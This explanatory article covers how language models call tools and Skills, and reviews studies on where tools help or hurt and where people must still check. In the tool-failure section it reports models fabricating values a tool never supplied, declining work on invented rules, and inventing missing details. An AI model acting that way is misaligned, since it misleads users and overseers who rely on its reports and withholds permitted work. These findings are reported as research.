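# Tools and plug-ins for language models: what they add on specialised work, and where people must still check

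## What a tool, a plug-in and a human in the loop are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it can explain how a mortgage works, but it cannot look up today's interest rates or submit an application. Developers therefore connect the model to tools, which are outside programs it can call, such as a calculator, a search engine, a simulator or a code interpreter, which runs program code and returns the output. A plug-in packages one or more tools so that a user can add them in one step. The harness is the software that offers the model its tools, runs its calls and returns the results. An agent is a model that works through a whole task this way, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing until it stops.

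Agents of this kind now do specialised work in software, finance and medicine. What happens inside a single tool call strongly affects how much the tools improve that work and where a person must still check it.

### One call from start to finish

In an example from *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The harness sends the model the question along with a description of a tool, with its name (get_weather), what it does, and the input it needs (a location). The description takes up part of the context, the limited amount of text a model can work from at once, and the developer pays for it even if the model never calls the tool. Partly for this reason, OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

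The model then writes a structured request instead of an answer, giving the name get_weather and putting "Paris" in the location field. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own", so the harness reads the request, passes "Paris" to a weather service and receives a short record giving 25 degrees Celsius. It adds this record to the conversation and sends the model the question, the tool description, the request and the result. The model now has the figure in its context and writes that it is 25°C in Paris today. If it needs something more, it writes another request, and the harness repeats the cycle until the model stops making requests.

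Some harnesses don't pause after each call. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, so several rounds of searching can pass before the developer's program receives a response. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a variant in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools and can return a smaller result. OpenAI recommends separate calls when each result needs fresh judgment from the model or when the work needs approval. The need for approval matters for oversight because a person can approve a step only if the process stops there.

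### Where a call can fail

The Paris example can go wrong at five points: choosing the tool, forming the request, running it, reading the result, and using the result in the answer.

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, distinguished several kinds of tool-use failure in 1,000 short tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needed a tool in 750 tasks and should have answered directly in the other 250, though tools were available. The best of 19 models called the right tool and used its result faithfully in 86.33% of the tasks that needed one. Most of its failures were skips (11.80% of those tasks), meaning that it either never called the tool or failed to produce a valid call. Unnecessary tool calls were rare except in one older model family, where Llama-3.1-70B called a tool in 77.73% of the tasks that needed none. Soni tested none of the flagship models released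 since July 2026, so the percentages are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often they occur now.

A model can choose the right tool but form the request badly. *ToolScan*, a 2024 study summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), listed seven recurring errors, including invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument values and needless repeats. Software now prevents some of these. OpenAI's strict mode forces a request to fit the tool's declared format, so a request with a missing location field cannot get through, but one with the wrong location can. If the user never named a city, the model may make one up. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites earlier work in which models tended to invent missing details when they should have asked for them.

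A tool can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately broke tools in the middle of 24 multi-step tasks and recorded what six older or smaller models did next. When the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, the models treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. Even that figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had broken nothing. In the Paris example, a quiet failure would be a weather service that returns 35 degrees instead of 25, in the right format and with no error message.

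Reading the result is harder when the result is long. *FAMA* (2026) describes agents that extract the wrong item from a verbose log or a nested record although the right one is there, and then base their next call on it. Models may also misreport a short result. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied tools that failed to supply a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the models never gave a dishonest answer. When the tool reported success but the value was empty, redacted, stale or garbled, up to 45.3% of responses either asserted a value that the tool had not supplied or declined on the basis of an invented rule. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded cut the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. Kraishan's more general instruction to check each result made no difference to detection. I think the two findings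 are compatible because an empty field is usually visible in the text and a shifted temperature is not.

There is no single right answer to how far a model should trust its tools. Soni's tools returned values that contradicted what a model would probably remember, and a model scored well by deferring to them. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) instead used tools that returned corrupted results, so deferring to them was an error. On average, agents carried the corrupted result into their final answer in 68.0% of cases for search and 35.5% for code execution. Often, nothing in the returned text shows which situation the model is in.

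### Tools, retrieved text and Skills

A tool lets a language model compute or act. Retrieved text gives it facts. The harness searches a collection of documents and places the relevant passages in the context. A Skill gives it a procedure, in the form of a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out one class of task. For a tax return, a calculator does the sums, retrieved text provides this year's allowances, and a Skill sets out the order in which an accountant fills in the form and what to reconcile before filing. Results for one of these additions do not carry over to the others.

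In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) liken the difference between stored facts and Skills to psychologists' distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it. They formally define a Skill as *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*), where *C* is the condition under which it applies (for example, that the taxpayer is self-employed), *π* is the policy that selects each step, *T* is the condition for stopping, and *R* is the name and inputs an agent uses to call it. A tool has a fixed interface but does not determine when to start, what to do next or when to stop. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count even a folder with a single file of instructions as a Skill, though it has no effect until a harness loads it.

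The categories overlap. A search engine is a tool whose output is retrieved text, and a Skill may contain a script for the agent to run.

### From plug-ins to models trained on tools

OpenAI launched plug-ins for its chatbot ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) lists Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram among the first outside partners, and researchers later tested the Wolfram plug-in with GPT-4. Each plug-in's developer wrote a manifest, a short file describing the service and how to call it. ChatGPT then placed the documentation for the plug-ins the user had enabled in the model's context. OpenAI itself hosted a web browser and a code interpreter, and limited both as a precaution. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter had no internet access. OpenAI stopped supporting plug-ins in April 2024.

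Function calling, the mechanism in the Paris example, lets developers describe their own tools directly to the model. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it expected open standards for such connections to emerge, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for linking models to outside tools and data, is now that standard. According to *Tool Calling*, documentation from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, the developer's own code runs a function tool, while Aleph Alpha's service connects to an MCP endpoint and handles the call itself. Anthropic's Skills followed in 2025, and Li and colleagues counted about two million in community collections. Anthropic has also trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs of tools with particular formats for editing files and running commands, and reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job. A tool's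 usefulness therefore depends partly on whether the model was trained on its format.

### Why the comparison must be paired

Suppose a hospital's old assistant answered 40 of 100 drug questions correctly, and a new one with access to a drug database answers 50. The database may explain the improvement, but so may a newer model, clearer instructions or easier questions. A paired comparison rules out these other explanations by giving the same model the same tasks with and without the addition. Li and colleagues, for instance, kept the instructions, the computing environment and the pass-or-fail tests identical and varied only access to the Skills.

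If the score then rises from 40% to 50%, the gain is 10 percentage points. Some researchers also report a normalised gain, which divides the rise by the room that was left:

*g* = (score with − score without) / (1 − score without) = (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17

The addition has closed about 17% of the remaining gap. Comparing results on the same tasks with and without the tool also shows which tasks were gained and which were lost. A rise of 10 tasks in 100 could mean 10 gained and none lost, or 25 gained and 15 lost. The second tool needs far closer supervision, even though the total rise is the same.

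One run per task is weak evidence because results vary by chance. Kraishan found that two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault introduced, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Li and colleagues discarded candidate tasks on which their conditions showed no measurable difference, which probably makes their average gain larger than it would be on an ordinary workload. A gain measured in one harness may also shrink in another. A paired comparison also doesn't show whether the money would have been better spent on a better model or a person.

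### Where the person stands

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person must prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise an action; and to machine learning, where a person's labels and corrections train the model. Oversight depends on whether the system can go ahead without the person.

Suppose an agent is fixing an overtime error in a company's payroll program. With a human in the loop, an engineer reads the fix and must approve it before it goes live. With a human on the loop, the fix goes live as soon as the agent finishes, while an engineer monitors alerts and can reverse the change, though some wages may already have been paid incorrectly. With a human over the loop, the head of payroll decides beforehand that the agent may change overtime rules but not bank details, and reviews the total number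 of pay errors each month. That review can lead to tighter rules for the next month, but it can't prevent errors in the current month's pay.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. An agent that waits for approval has a gate, so it does nothing if the engineer doesn't respond. An agent that gives the engineer ten minutes to object and then proceeds has a switch, even if the two screens look similar. A compulsory signature counts as a gate even if the signer barely reads the page, so the term describes the person's position, not the quality of the check. Baum and Laux treat advance limits and periodic review as forms of on-the-loop control, but Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call them "over the loop". The separate name is useful because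 a person over the loop cannot stop an individual decision before it takes effect.

An automated feedback loop needs no person between one step and the next. The payroll agent edits the code, a set of tests runs, the agent receives the number of failures as a score, and it edits again until every test passes. The tests are a verifier, a check that determines whether an output is right without relying on the judgment of the model that produced it. A proof checker in mathematics is another. If the agent grades its own repair and continues from that grade, the loop is still automated but has no verifier. A verifier can also be incomplete. If no test covers night shifts, the code can pass every test and still underpay the night staff.

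These arrangements can be combined. The payroll agent might run its tests fifty times unattended, then wait for a person to approve the repair before it goes live. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of the automated loops in a public collection for coding agents, concentrated where actions were destructive, involved money, or affected live or outside systems. Hospitals can divide oversight among several people. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides a single faulty reading, a safety officer looks for patterns across many readings, and a committee restricts the system to certain groups of patients. One person can also have several roles at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency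 too fast for anyone to intervene, so the only human control over the braking is a setting chosen in advance.

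## The same model tested with and without tools

*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) reports tests that began three months after OpenAI launched plug-ins for ChatGPT. The computer scientists Ernest Davis of New York University and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas, who was then on leave at OpenAI, wrote 105 original problems in mathematics and science. They gave each problem to GPT-4 with the Wolfram Alpha plug-in, which computes formulas and looks up scientific data, and again with Code Interpreter.

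Thirty-two of the problems asked for tedious calculations, such as finding the gravitational force between a shell of gold and a shell of copper. Another 53 needed no calculation, such as what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. The other 20 were numerical questions that a curious person might ask. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 scored 8.25 out of 32 on the tedious calculations, 30.7 out of 53 on the calculation-free problems and 14.3 out of 20 on the rest. With Code Interpreter, it scored 10, 34.2 and 13.8. Random guessing would have earned about 22.6 on the calculation-free problems.

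Davis and Aaronson were confident that either plug-in made GPT-4 significantly stronger, but they admitted they had no experimental evidence for this because they had run only a few problems on GPT-4 alone. Their scores therefore measure how well GPT-4 performed with each plug-in, but not how much the plug-ins added.

Their tables contain a rough substitute for the missing test of GPT-4 without tools. On the calculation-free set, GPT-4 called Code Interpreter on only 3 of 53 problems, so it answered nearly all of them without a tool. With the other plug-in, it called Wolfram Alpha on 23 of the same problems and scored 3.5 points lower. The difference is largest on 12 questions about whether three cities lie in clockwise order. GPT-4 got 5 right when it consulted Wolfram Alpha on all 12, and 9 right in the Code Interpreter run, where it called no tool. Random guessing would get 6 right on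 average, so luck may explain much of this difference, but there is no sign that Wolfram Alpha helped.

### When the model and the tool fail to connect

Many of the failures were in the communication between GPT-4 and the plug-in. On a problem that required sorting historical events by date, GPT-4 sent Wolfram Alpha 40 unsuccessful requests for the date of the Hundred Years' War, then stopped and scored zero. GPT-4 can give that date without any plug-in. In the Code Interpreter run, it called no tool on this problem and scored 0.96 out of 1.

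Davis and Aaronson called some of GPT-4's failures with Wolfram Alpha "interface" failures. In one, Wolfram Alpha returned the right distance in metres, but the answer had to be in astronomical units. Only one division remained, and GPT-4 made eight calls without completing it. Some calls were pointless. GPT-4 once sent Wolfram Alpha the formula *F* = *ma* to solve for *F* and received "a m".

A better interface would have recovered only some of the lost marks. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha got 23 of the 32 tedious calculations completely wrong, and Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of those failures to a misunderstood problem or a wrong analysis, which a calculator can't correct. They suggested that a person work alongside the system, asking several questions and checking whether the results looked reasonable, though they tried this in only two cases.

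### A newer model overtakes the plug-ins

In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It had no plug-ins, which OpenAI no longer supported. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, counted 48 of its answers to the 53 calculation-free problems as right. GPT-4 had got 28 fully right with Wolfram Alpha and 31 with Code Interpreter. On the tedious calculations, o1-preview got 24 right, compared with 6 for GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and 10 with Code Interpreter. On the curious ones, it got 18 right, compared with 13 with Wolfram Alpha and 12 with Code Interpreter.

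These figures are approximate. Davis ran only three of the 12 clockwise questions and credited o1-preview with the rest because it had found a reliable method. His lists of wrong answers don't quite match his totals, so a count may be off by one or two. The problems and answers had also been online for a year, though Davis doubted that this had much effect. None of these problems comes close to explaining the rise from 10 to 24.

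On these problems, a newer model without plug-ins overtook the older model with plug-ins in about thirteen months. A company that had built a product around the Wolfram plug-in in 2023 would have done better a year later by changing the model. But Davis compared two different models and did not test o1-preview with a tool, so the comparison doesn't show whether a tool would have improved its results.

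One of o1-preview's errors suggests where a tool would still have helped. Davis asked how many total lunar eclipses took place between Jules Verne's death and the first Moon landing. The model got both dates right, but the list of eclipses it attributed to NASA bore no relation to NASA's actual list. Better reasoning can correct a badly chosen formula, but it can't supply a record the model doesn't have or carry out a computation too large to do in text.

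### A simulator that reasoning could not replace

Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) tested a computation of that kind in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*. PHREEQC is a free program that simulates chemical reactions in water. Engineers use it, for example, to predict whether minerals will build up inside a geothermal well. The test has 200 multiple-choice questions based on 21 simulated situations, and each question has one right answer that PHREEQC can compute.

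The team tested six models on the questions in four arms. In the direct arm, the model simply answered, and in the chain-of-thought arm, it wrote out its reasoning first. In the other two arms, it worked as an agent, writing an input file that described the water and minerals, running PHREEQC, searching the output for the relevant number and saving its choice of A, B, C or D. It had at most 24 steps, and a missing answer counted as wrong.

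The two agent arms differed only in how the harness returned the simulator's output. In one, the agent received an outline of section names and line numbers and had to open the sections it wanted. In the other, it received the raw text, with the middle cut out if the text was longer than 100,000 characters.

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Simulator, outline | Simulator, raw text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
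| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

With the simulator, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 42.0% to 83.5%. Extra reasoning had little effect by comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 140 times as much text in the chain-of-thought arm as in the direct arm and gained 6 percentage points, while Opus lost 4. Opus reasons internally by default, so its two arms without tools differ less than Sonnet's. Newer versions have since replaced these models and may score higher without tools, but the questions require numerical results precise enough to separate four options, which models can rarely calculate without tools.

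### Answers kept, gained and lost

Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's direct answers with its agent answers, question by question.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 84 of 200 questions correctly without tools and 167 (83.5%) with the simulator and the outline. It kept 70 of its original correct answers, lost 14 and gained 97. Its retention, the share of previously correct answers that it kept, was 70/84, or 83.3%. GPT-5.1 kept 46 answers, lost 32 and gained 62, for a retention of 59.0%.

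Zhang and colleagues conclude that a tool never just adds correct answers, because the model also loses some that it got right without the tool. Their count of lost answers is sound, but it is weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because many of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Always choosing A would score 31.5% on this test, and the models without tools scored between 27.0% and 42.0%. Sonnet chose C on 101 questions, although C was right on only 48.

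A simple calculation supports this reading. If getting a question right without the simulator made no difference to a model's chance of getting it right with the simulator, Opus would keep about 83.5% of the 84 answers it got right without it, or 70, which is the number it kept. The same calculation comes within five answers of the actual figure for each of the other four models that Zhang and colleagues analysed this way. If the models had really known the answers they started with, they should have kept more of them.

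Correct answers lost when a tool is added matter more if the model already did well without it. If an assistant answers 90 questions in 100 correctly, a tool can fix at most 10 answers but could spoil up to 90. Counting the correct answers kept and lost would then be more useful than the average score.

### How the output reaches the model

The three strongest models scored only 0.5 to 2.5 points higher with an outline than with raw text, but they read 11% to 57% less text, which makes each answer cheaper. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 7.5 to 9.5 points lower with the outline. Both came from the same company as GPT-5.4, so having different developers does not explain the difference. It seems to depend on whether a model can navigate a long document using a list of headings.

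Gemini 3 Flash had the most trouble with the outline. It scored 23.5%, compared with 40.5% when reasoning without tools and 47.0% with the raw text. The score was low because the model gave no answer on 150 of the 200 questions, having used up its steps navigating the simulator's output. It got 47 of the other 50 right.

Those 50 questions may have been the easy ones. Even so, a missing answer is easier to catch than a wrong one, which looks the same as a right one. When an answer is missing, the user can run the question again or do the work by hand.

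Giving the models more raw text did not reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues raised the text limit from 100,000 to 500,000 characters for the three GPT models on the 37 questions with the longest outputs. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each lost about 5 points, while GPT-5.1 gained 8.

### Adding a written procedure

Unlike PHREEQC, which supplied a computation, a Skill supplies a procedure. Li and colleagues measured the effect of Skills on 87 tasks, most of which would take a human specialist between one and four hours. They ran each of 18 combinations of model and harness on every task three times with the Skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. With the Skills, the average pass rate rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%.

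Contributors drew the Skills from public collections or from their own professional experience. To keep the Skills from giving away the answers, reviewers rejected any that contained a task's expected output or its specific file names. The instructions never told the agent which Skill to use, so it had to find the right one itself.

All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The harness accounted for some of the variation. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and 11.1 in OpenHands, an independent one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in their developers' own harnesses.

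The gains varied by field as well. The last column below shows the normalised gain, worked out from the two pass rates.

| Field | Tasks | Without Skills | With Skills | Gain (pp) | Gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
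| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Li and colleagues think the Skills helped most where the models' training data contained few examples of the procedure. Processing a scientific signal often depends on steps that specialists teach one another but seldom publish. Public code and mathematics are plentiful, so a Skill for those fields often repeats what the model has already learned. The explanation is plausible, but some fields have so few tasks that one or two could change their ranking.

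Nearly half of the overall gain also came from the ten tasks that benefited most, which gained 67 points on average. On one of them the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. Li and colleagues found that the Skills for these ten tasks contained ready-made scripts with sensible default settings, notes on the quirks of particular data sources, and details of the file format that the tests required. An agent that learns the required format may pass a test it would otherwise have failed, even if it does the scientific work no better. The format matters in a real office too, but a colleague could quickly fix it.

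Compact and standard-length Skills raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7. The longest Skills may have belonged to harder tasks, so this doesn't prove that shortening a Skill would improve it. It is evidence against the idea that any extra text would have produced the gains, though Li and colleagues did not test that directly with irrelevant text of the same length. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves did not produce the gains.

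The Skills slightly lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest fall was 7.4 points, or 4 runs out of 54. In the runs that Li and colleagues inspected, the Skill typically called for an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or required software that the agent could not debug.

### Chemistry: the grader changes the result

The simulator and Skills studies scored every run with fixed tests. The best-known early claim that tools help in chemistry relied on graders' opinions, and the graders disagreed.

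Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, connected GPT-4 to 18 tools and called the result ChemCrow. The tools could search the literature, look up molecules, plan a synthesis and send instructions to a robotic laboratory. ChemCrow planned and ran successful syntheses of an insect repellent and three known catalysts. It also helped to find a new light-absorbing molecule, although the molecule's absorption peaked at 336 nanometres, not the target of 369.

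Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools on 14 tasks. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow, but a second copy of GPT-4, acting as a teacher marking two students, gave the higher average grade to GPT-4 without tools.

The experts judged whether the chemistry was correct, whether the reasoning was good and how much of the task the answer completed. They found false chemistry in GPT-4's fluent answers. The GPT-4 grader usually based its marks on how fluent and complete an answer seemed, and it had no way to look up missing facts. If GPT-4 wrongly predicted that a reaction would work, it would make that mistake both when writing an answer and when marking one. Bran and colleagues also told the grader to consider whether the answer addressed the task and whether the overall thinking was right, which is a looser standard than correct chemistry. The grader's disagreement with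 the experts therefore reflects both its gaps in chemistry and its looser instructions.

GPT-4 alone did better on a few easy tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could recall the whole procedure from its training data. This exception proved important when other researchers tested a wider range of chemistry.

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built an improved version of ChemCrow with 29 tools. They compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without these tools on specialised tasks and exam questions. The table shows four of the 14 specialised tasks, with 50 examples each, followed by the three sets of exam questions.

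| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Name a molecule from its structure | 0.0% | 70.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12.0% | 78.0% | 22.0% | 80.0% |
| Find ingredients for a target molecule | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44.0% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
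| College calculation questions | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate exam questions | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

The tools greatly improved scores on three of the specialised tasks but lowered them in five of six comparisons on the exam questions. Yu and colleagues concluded that tools bring no consistent gain across chemistry as a whole. This is compatible with ChemCrow's successes, because most of its 14 tasks were about making compounds, where specialised tools help most. When Yu and colleagues ran ChemCrow with GPT-4o, it predicted the right reaction product 72.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the base model, but it scored only 43.3% on the school and college exam questions, compared with the base model's 80.5%.

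With a chemist's help, Yu and colleagues traced the errors their agent made when it ran on GPT-4o. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of the errors came from the tools, mainly neural networks that sometimes predict reactions or properties wrongly. The agent had usually chosen the right tool and used it correctly. On the school and college exam questions, more than 90% of the errors were mistakes in reasoning, often a small slip in an otherwise sensible solution. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output interfered with the model's reasoning about the chemistry. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be less affected, but they also need less help with exam questions.

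### Medicine: tools, documents and missing information

Cancer specialists have to combine scans, tissue slides, genetic results and treatment guidelines, most of which a language model cannot produce from memory. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making in oncology*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 tools for each part of the job. One tool outlined tumours on scans and another predicted mutations from images of tissue. The model could also use a calculator, search the web and a cancer-gene database, and retrieve passages from about 6,800 medical documents.

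The team wrote 20 realistic patient cases and listed 109 statements that good answers should contain. GPT-4 alone supplied 30.3% of them, and the agent supplied 87.2%. In one case the agent outlined a tumour on two scans taken at different times, passed both areas to the calculator and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14.

In this paired comparison, Ferber and colleagues gave GPT-4 the tools and the retrieved documents together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 57-point difference. The comparison also mixes the model's ability with its access to information. When a treatment depends on whether a tumour has grown, a model that can't measure the scans is bound to give a vague answer, however well it understands cancer. A fairer test of the tools' value to a hospital would give GPT-4 alone the written radiology report that a doctor would normally have.

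Four medical experts judged 223 of the agent's 245 paragraphs correct, 16 wrong but not damaging and 6 harmful. About a quarter of its references were irrelevant or wrong. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* says the study demonstrates technical feasibility rather than clinical effectiveness, which seems right for a study of 20 simulated patients.

The result is clearer for a simpler medical task, using fixed formulas to estimate risks such as a patient's chance of having a stroke. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* summarises an experiment in which Goodell and colleagues gave models a dedicated calculator for each formula. Wrong answers fell from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models and from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. The dedicated calculators also worked better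 than retrieved text or a code interpreter alone. With retrieved text, the model still has to apply the formula, and with a code interpreter it first has to write the formula correctly, but with a dedicated calculator it only has to enter the patient's details.

More recent medical agents are harder to test with and without tools. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that uses 11 tools to order tests, read the results and prescribe treatment in a simulated hospital record system. The main comparison is with physicians. MIRA could not order a blood test without its tools, so a score for the same model without them would mean little.

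Ye, Wen and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *AgroTools*, which tested 13 models on 539 questions about images of crops, pests and farmland, with 14 tools available. Some questions required the model to draw a chart or process an image file, which it can't do without a tool. The researchers left those questions out of the test without tools so that an impossible task would not count as a failure of the model.

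### What separates large gains from small ones

A model's starting score is a poor predictor of how much it will gain, although a low score leaves more room for improvement. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 started 3 points apart on the geochemistry questions, but Opus gained almost three times as much with the outline. Without Skills, the models passed similar shares of the natural science and mathematics tasks, but the gain from Skills was three times as large in natural science.

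What the model is missing matters more, and the largest gains came when the addition supplied something specific that the model lacked, such as a simulated concentration, the area of a tumour, the product of a reaction or a specialist's procedure. Tools got in the way on chemistry exam questions, which mostly require the model to connect facts it already has. The tasks where tools help change as models improve. In 2023 a calculator could make up for some of GPT-4's weaknesses in school-level science, but a year later o1-preview no longer had most of those weaknesses. Tools that supply current records, physical measurements or very large computations should stay useful longer, since a model cannot get these by reasoning better.

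The model must also be able to operate the tool. In the oncology study, GPT-4 made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required (87.5%). Two older open models, Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, completed only 39.1% and 7.8%, often because they left out necessary inputs or supplied wrong ones. In agriculture, Ye and colleagues also found that stronger models gained more from the tools, while weaker ones struggled with the long instructions, made invalid requests and recovered badly from errors. Tools can therefore widen the gap between a strong model and a weak one. Skills sometimes narrow it, perhaps because following a short written procedure is easier than operating a simulator. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weakest models that Li and colleagues tested, passed 34.9% of tasks with Skills, slightly more than the much stronger GLM 5.1 passed without them.

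Once a model can operate a tool well, the quality of the tool limits the result. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 42.0% at finding ingredients for a target molecule because both relied on the same imperfect predictor. A better language model would probably not have scored much higher with the same predictor.

When Opus failed on the geochemistry questions, the cause was often an input file that ran without an error message but described the chemistry wrongly, for example by leaving out a keyword for electrical charge. The simulator then computed a precise answer to the wrong problem. To catch this, a reviewer has to read the input file as well as the model's explanation, and know enough geochemistry to notice the error.

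## Why adding a tool can lower the score

In the last section, GPT-4o did worse on chemistry exams with tools than without, and the models tested on PHREEQC-MCQ-200 got some questions wrong with tools that they had answered correctly on their own. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (2023) compared strong methods that used no tools with several ways of prompting models to use tools such as search engines and calculators. The methods without tools did about as well and cost far less to run. The models in that comparison learned to use each tool from a few examples in the prompt. Developers now train models to call tools, but researchers still found in 2026 that tools sometimes lowered scores.

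### Splitting the loss into three parts

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tried to find out which part of using a tool lowers the score. They took 500 school maths problems and made four altered versions of each by adding sentences that don't help solve it, giving 2,500 problems including the originals. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. An altered version might add that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer.

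Each model attempted the problems under four conditions. In the first, it reasoned step by step and answered. In the second, it received the prompt format used for tool calls but had no tool. In the third, it could call a calculator, but the calculator returned a placeholder instead of a result. In the fourth, it could call a working calculator.

| Model | Plain reasoning | Tool-call format only | Useless calculator | Working calculator |
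|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.44% | 84.84% | 30.64% | 52.08% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.40% | 78.56% | 50.92% | 75.76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72% | 86.76% | 48.84% | 76.60% |

All three models did best with no calculator at all. Subtracting each score from the next splits the loss into three parts. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they are:

- prompt format: 78.56 − 91.40 = −12.84 points
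- calling protocol: 50.92 − 78.56 = −27.64 points
- real execution: 75.76 − 50.92 = +24.84 points

The sum is −15.64 points, the whole difference in score between plain reasoning and the working calculator. Zhang and colleagues call the loss caused by the calling protocol the "tool-use tax". In their account, the calculator's results raise the score by less than the protocol lowers it.

The problem also occurs when a question contains no distracting sentences, although the paper presents it as arising when they are present. On the unaltered problems, Qwen3-32B scored 94.0% by plain reasoning and 77.6% with the calculator. That 16.4-point gap is slightly larger than the gap across all versions.

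### What a useless calculator measures

The total loss is reliable, but the split between the protocol and the execution is not. Zhang and colleagues told the models to use the calculator for all arithmetic and never compute anything themselves. A model that follows this instruction cannot finish a calculation when the calculator returns a placeholder. Some of the 27.64 points that Qwen3-32B lost at this step therefore come from the broken calculator, and a user with a working one would not lose them. Likewise, some of the 24.84 points it then gained only reverse that loss.

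Suppose the broken calculator caused 20 of the lost points. The protocol would then lower the score by 7.64 points, and the working calculator would raise it by 4.84. The total change would still be −15.64, so the sizes of the two effects can't be worked out from the total.

A safer calculation leaves out the useless calculator and compares the tool-call format alone with the working tool. At that step, Qwen3-32B lost only 2.80 points, compared with 10.16 for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.76 for Qwen3-4B. The two Qwen3 models showed the same overall pattern for different reasons. Most of Qwen3-32B's loss came from the change in format, before it had any tool to call, while nearly all of Qwen3-4B's came when the calculator was added.

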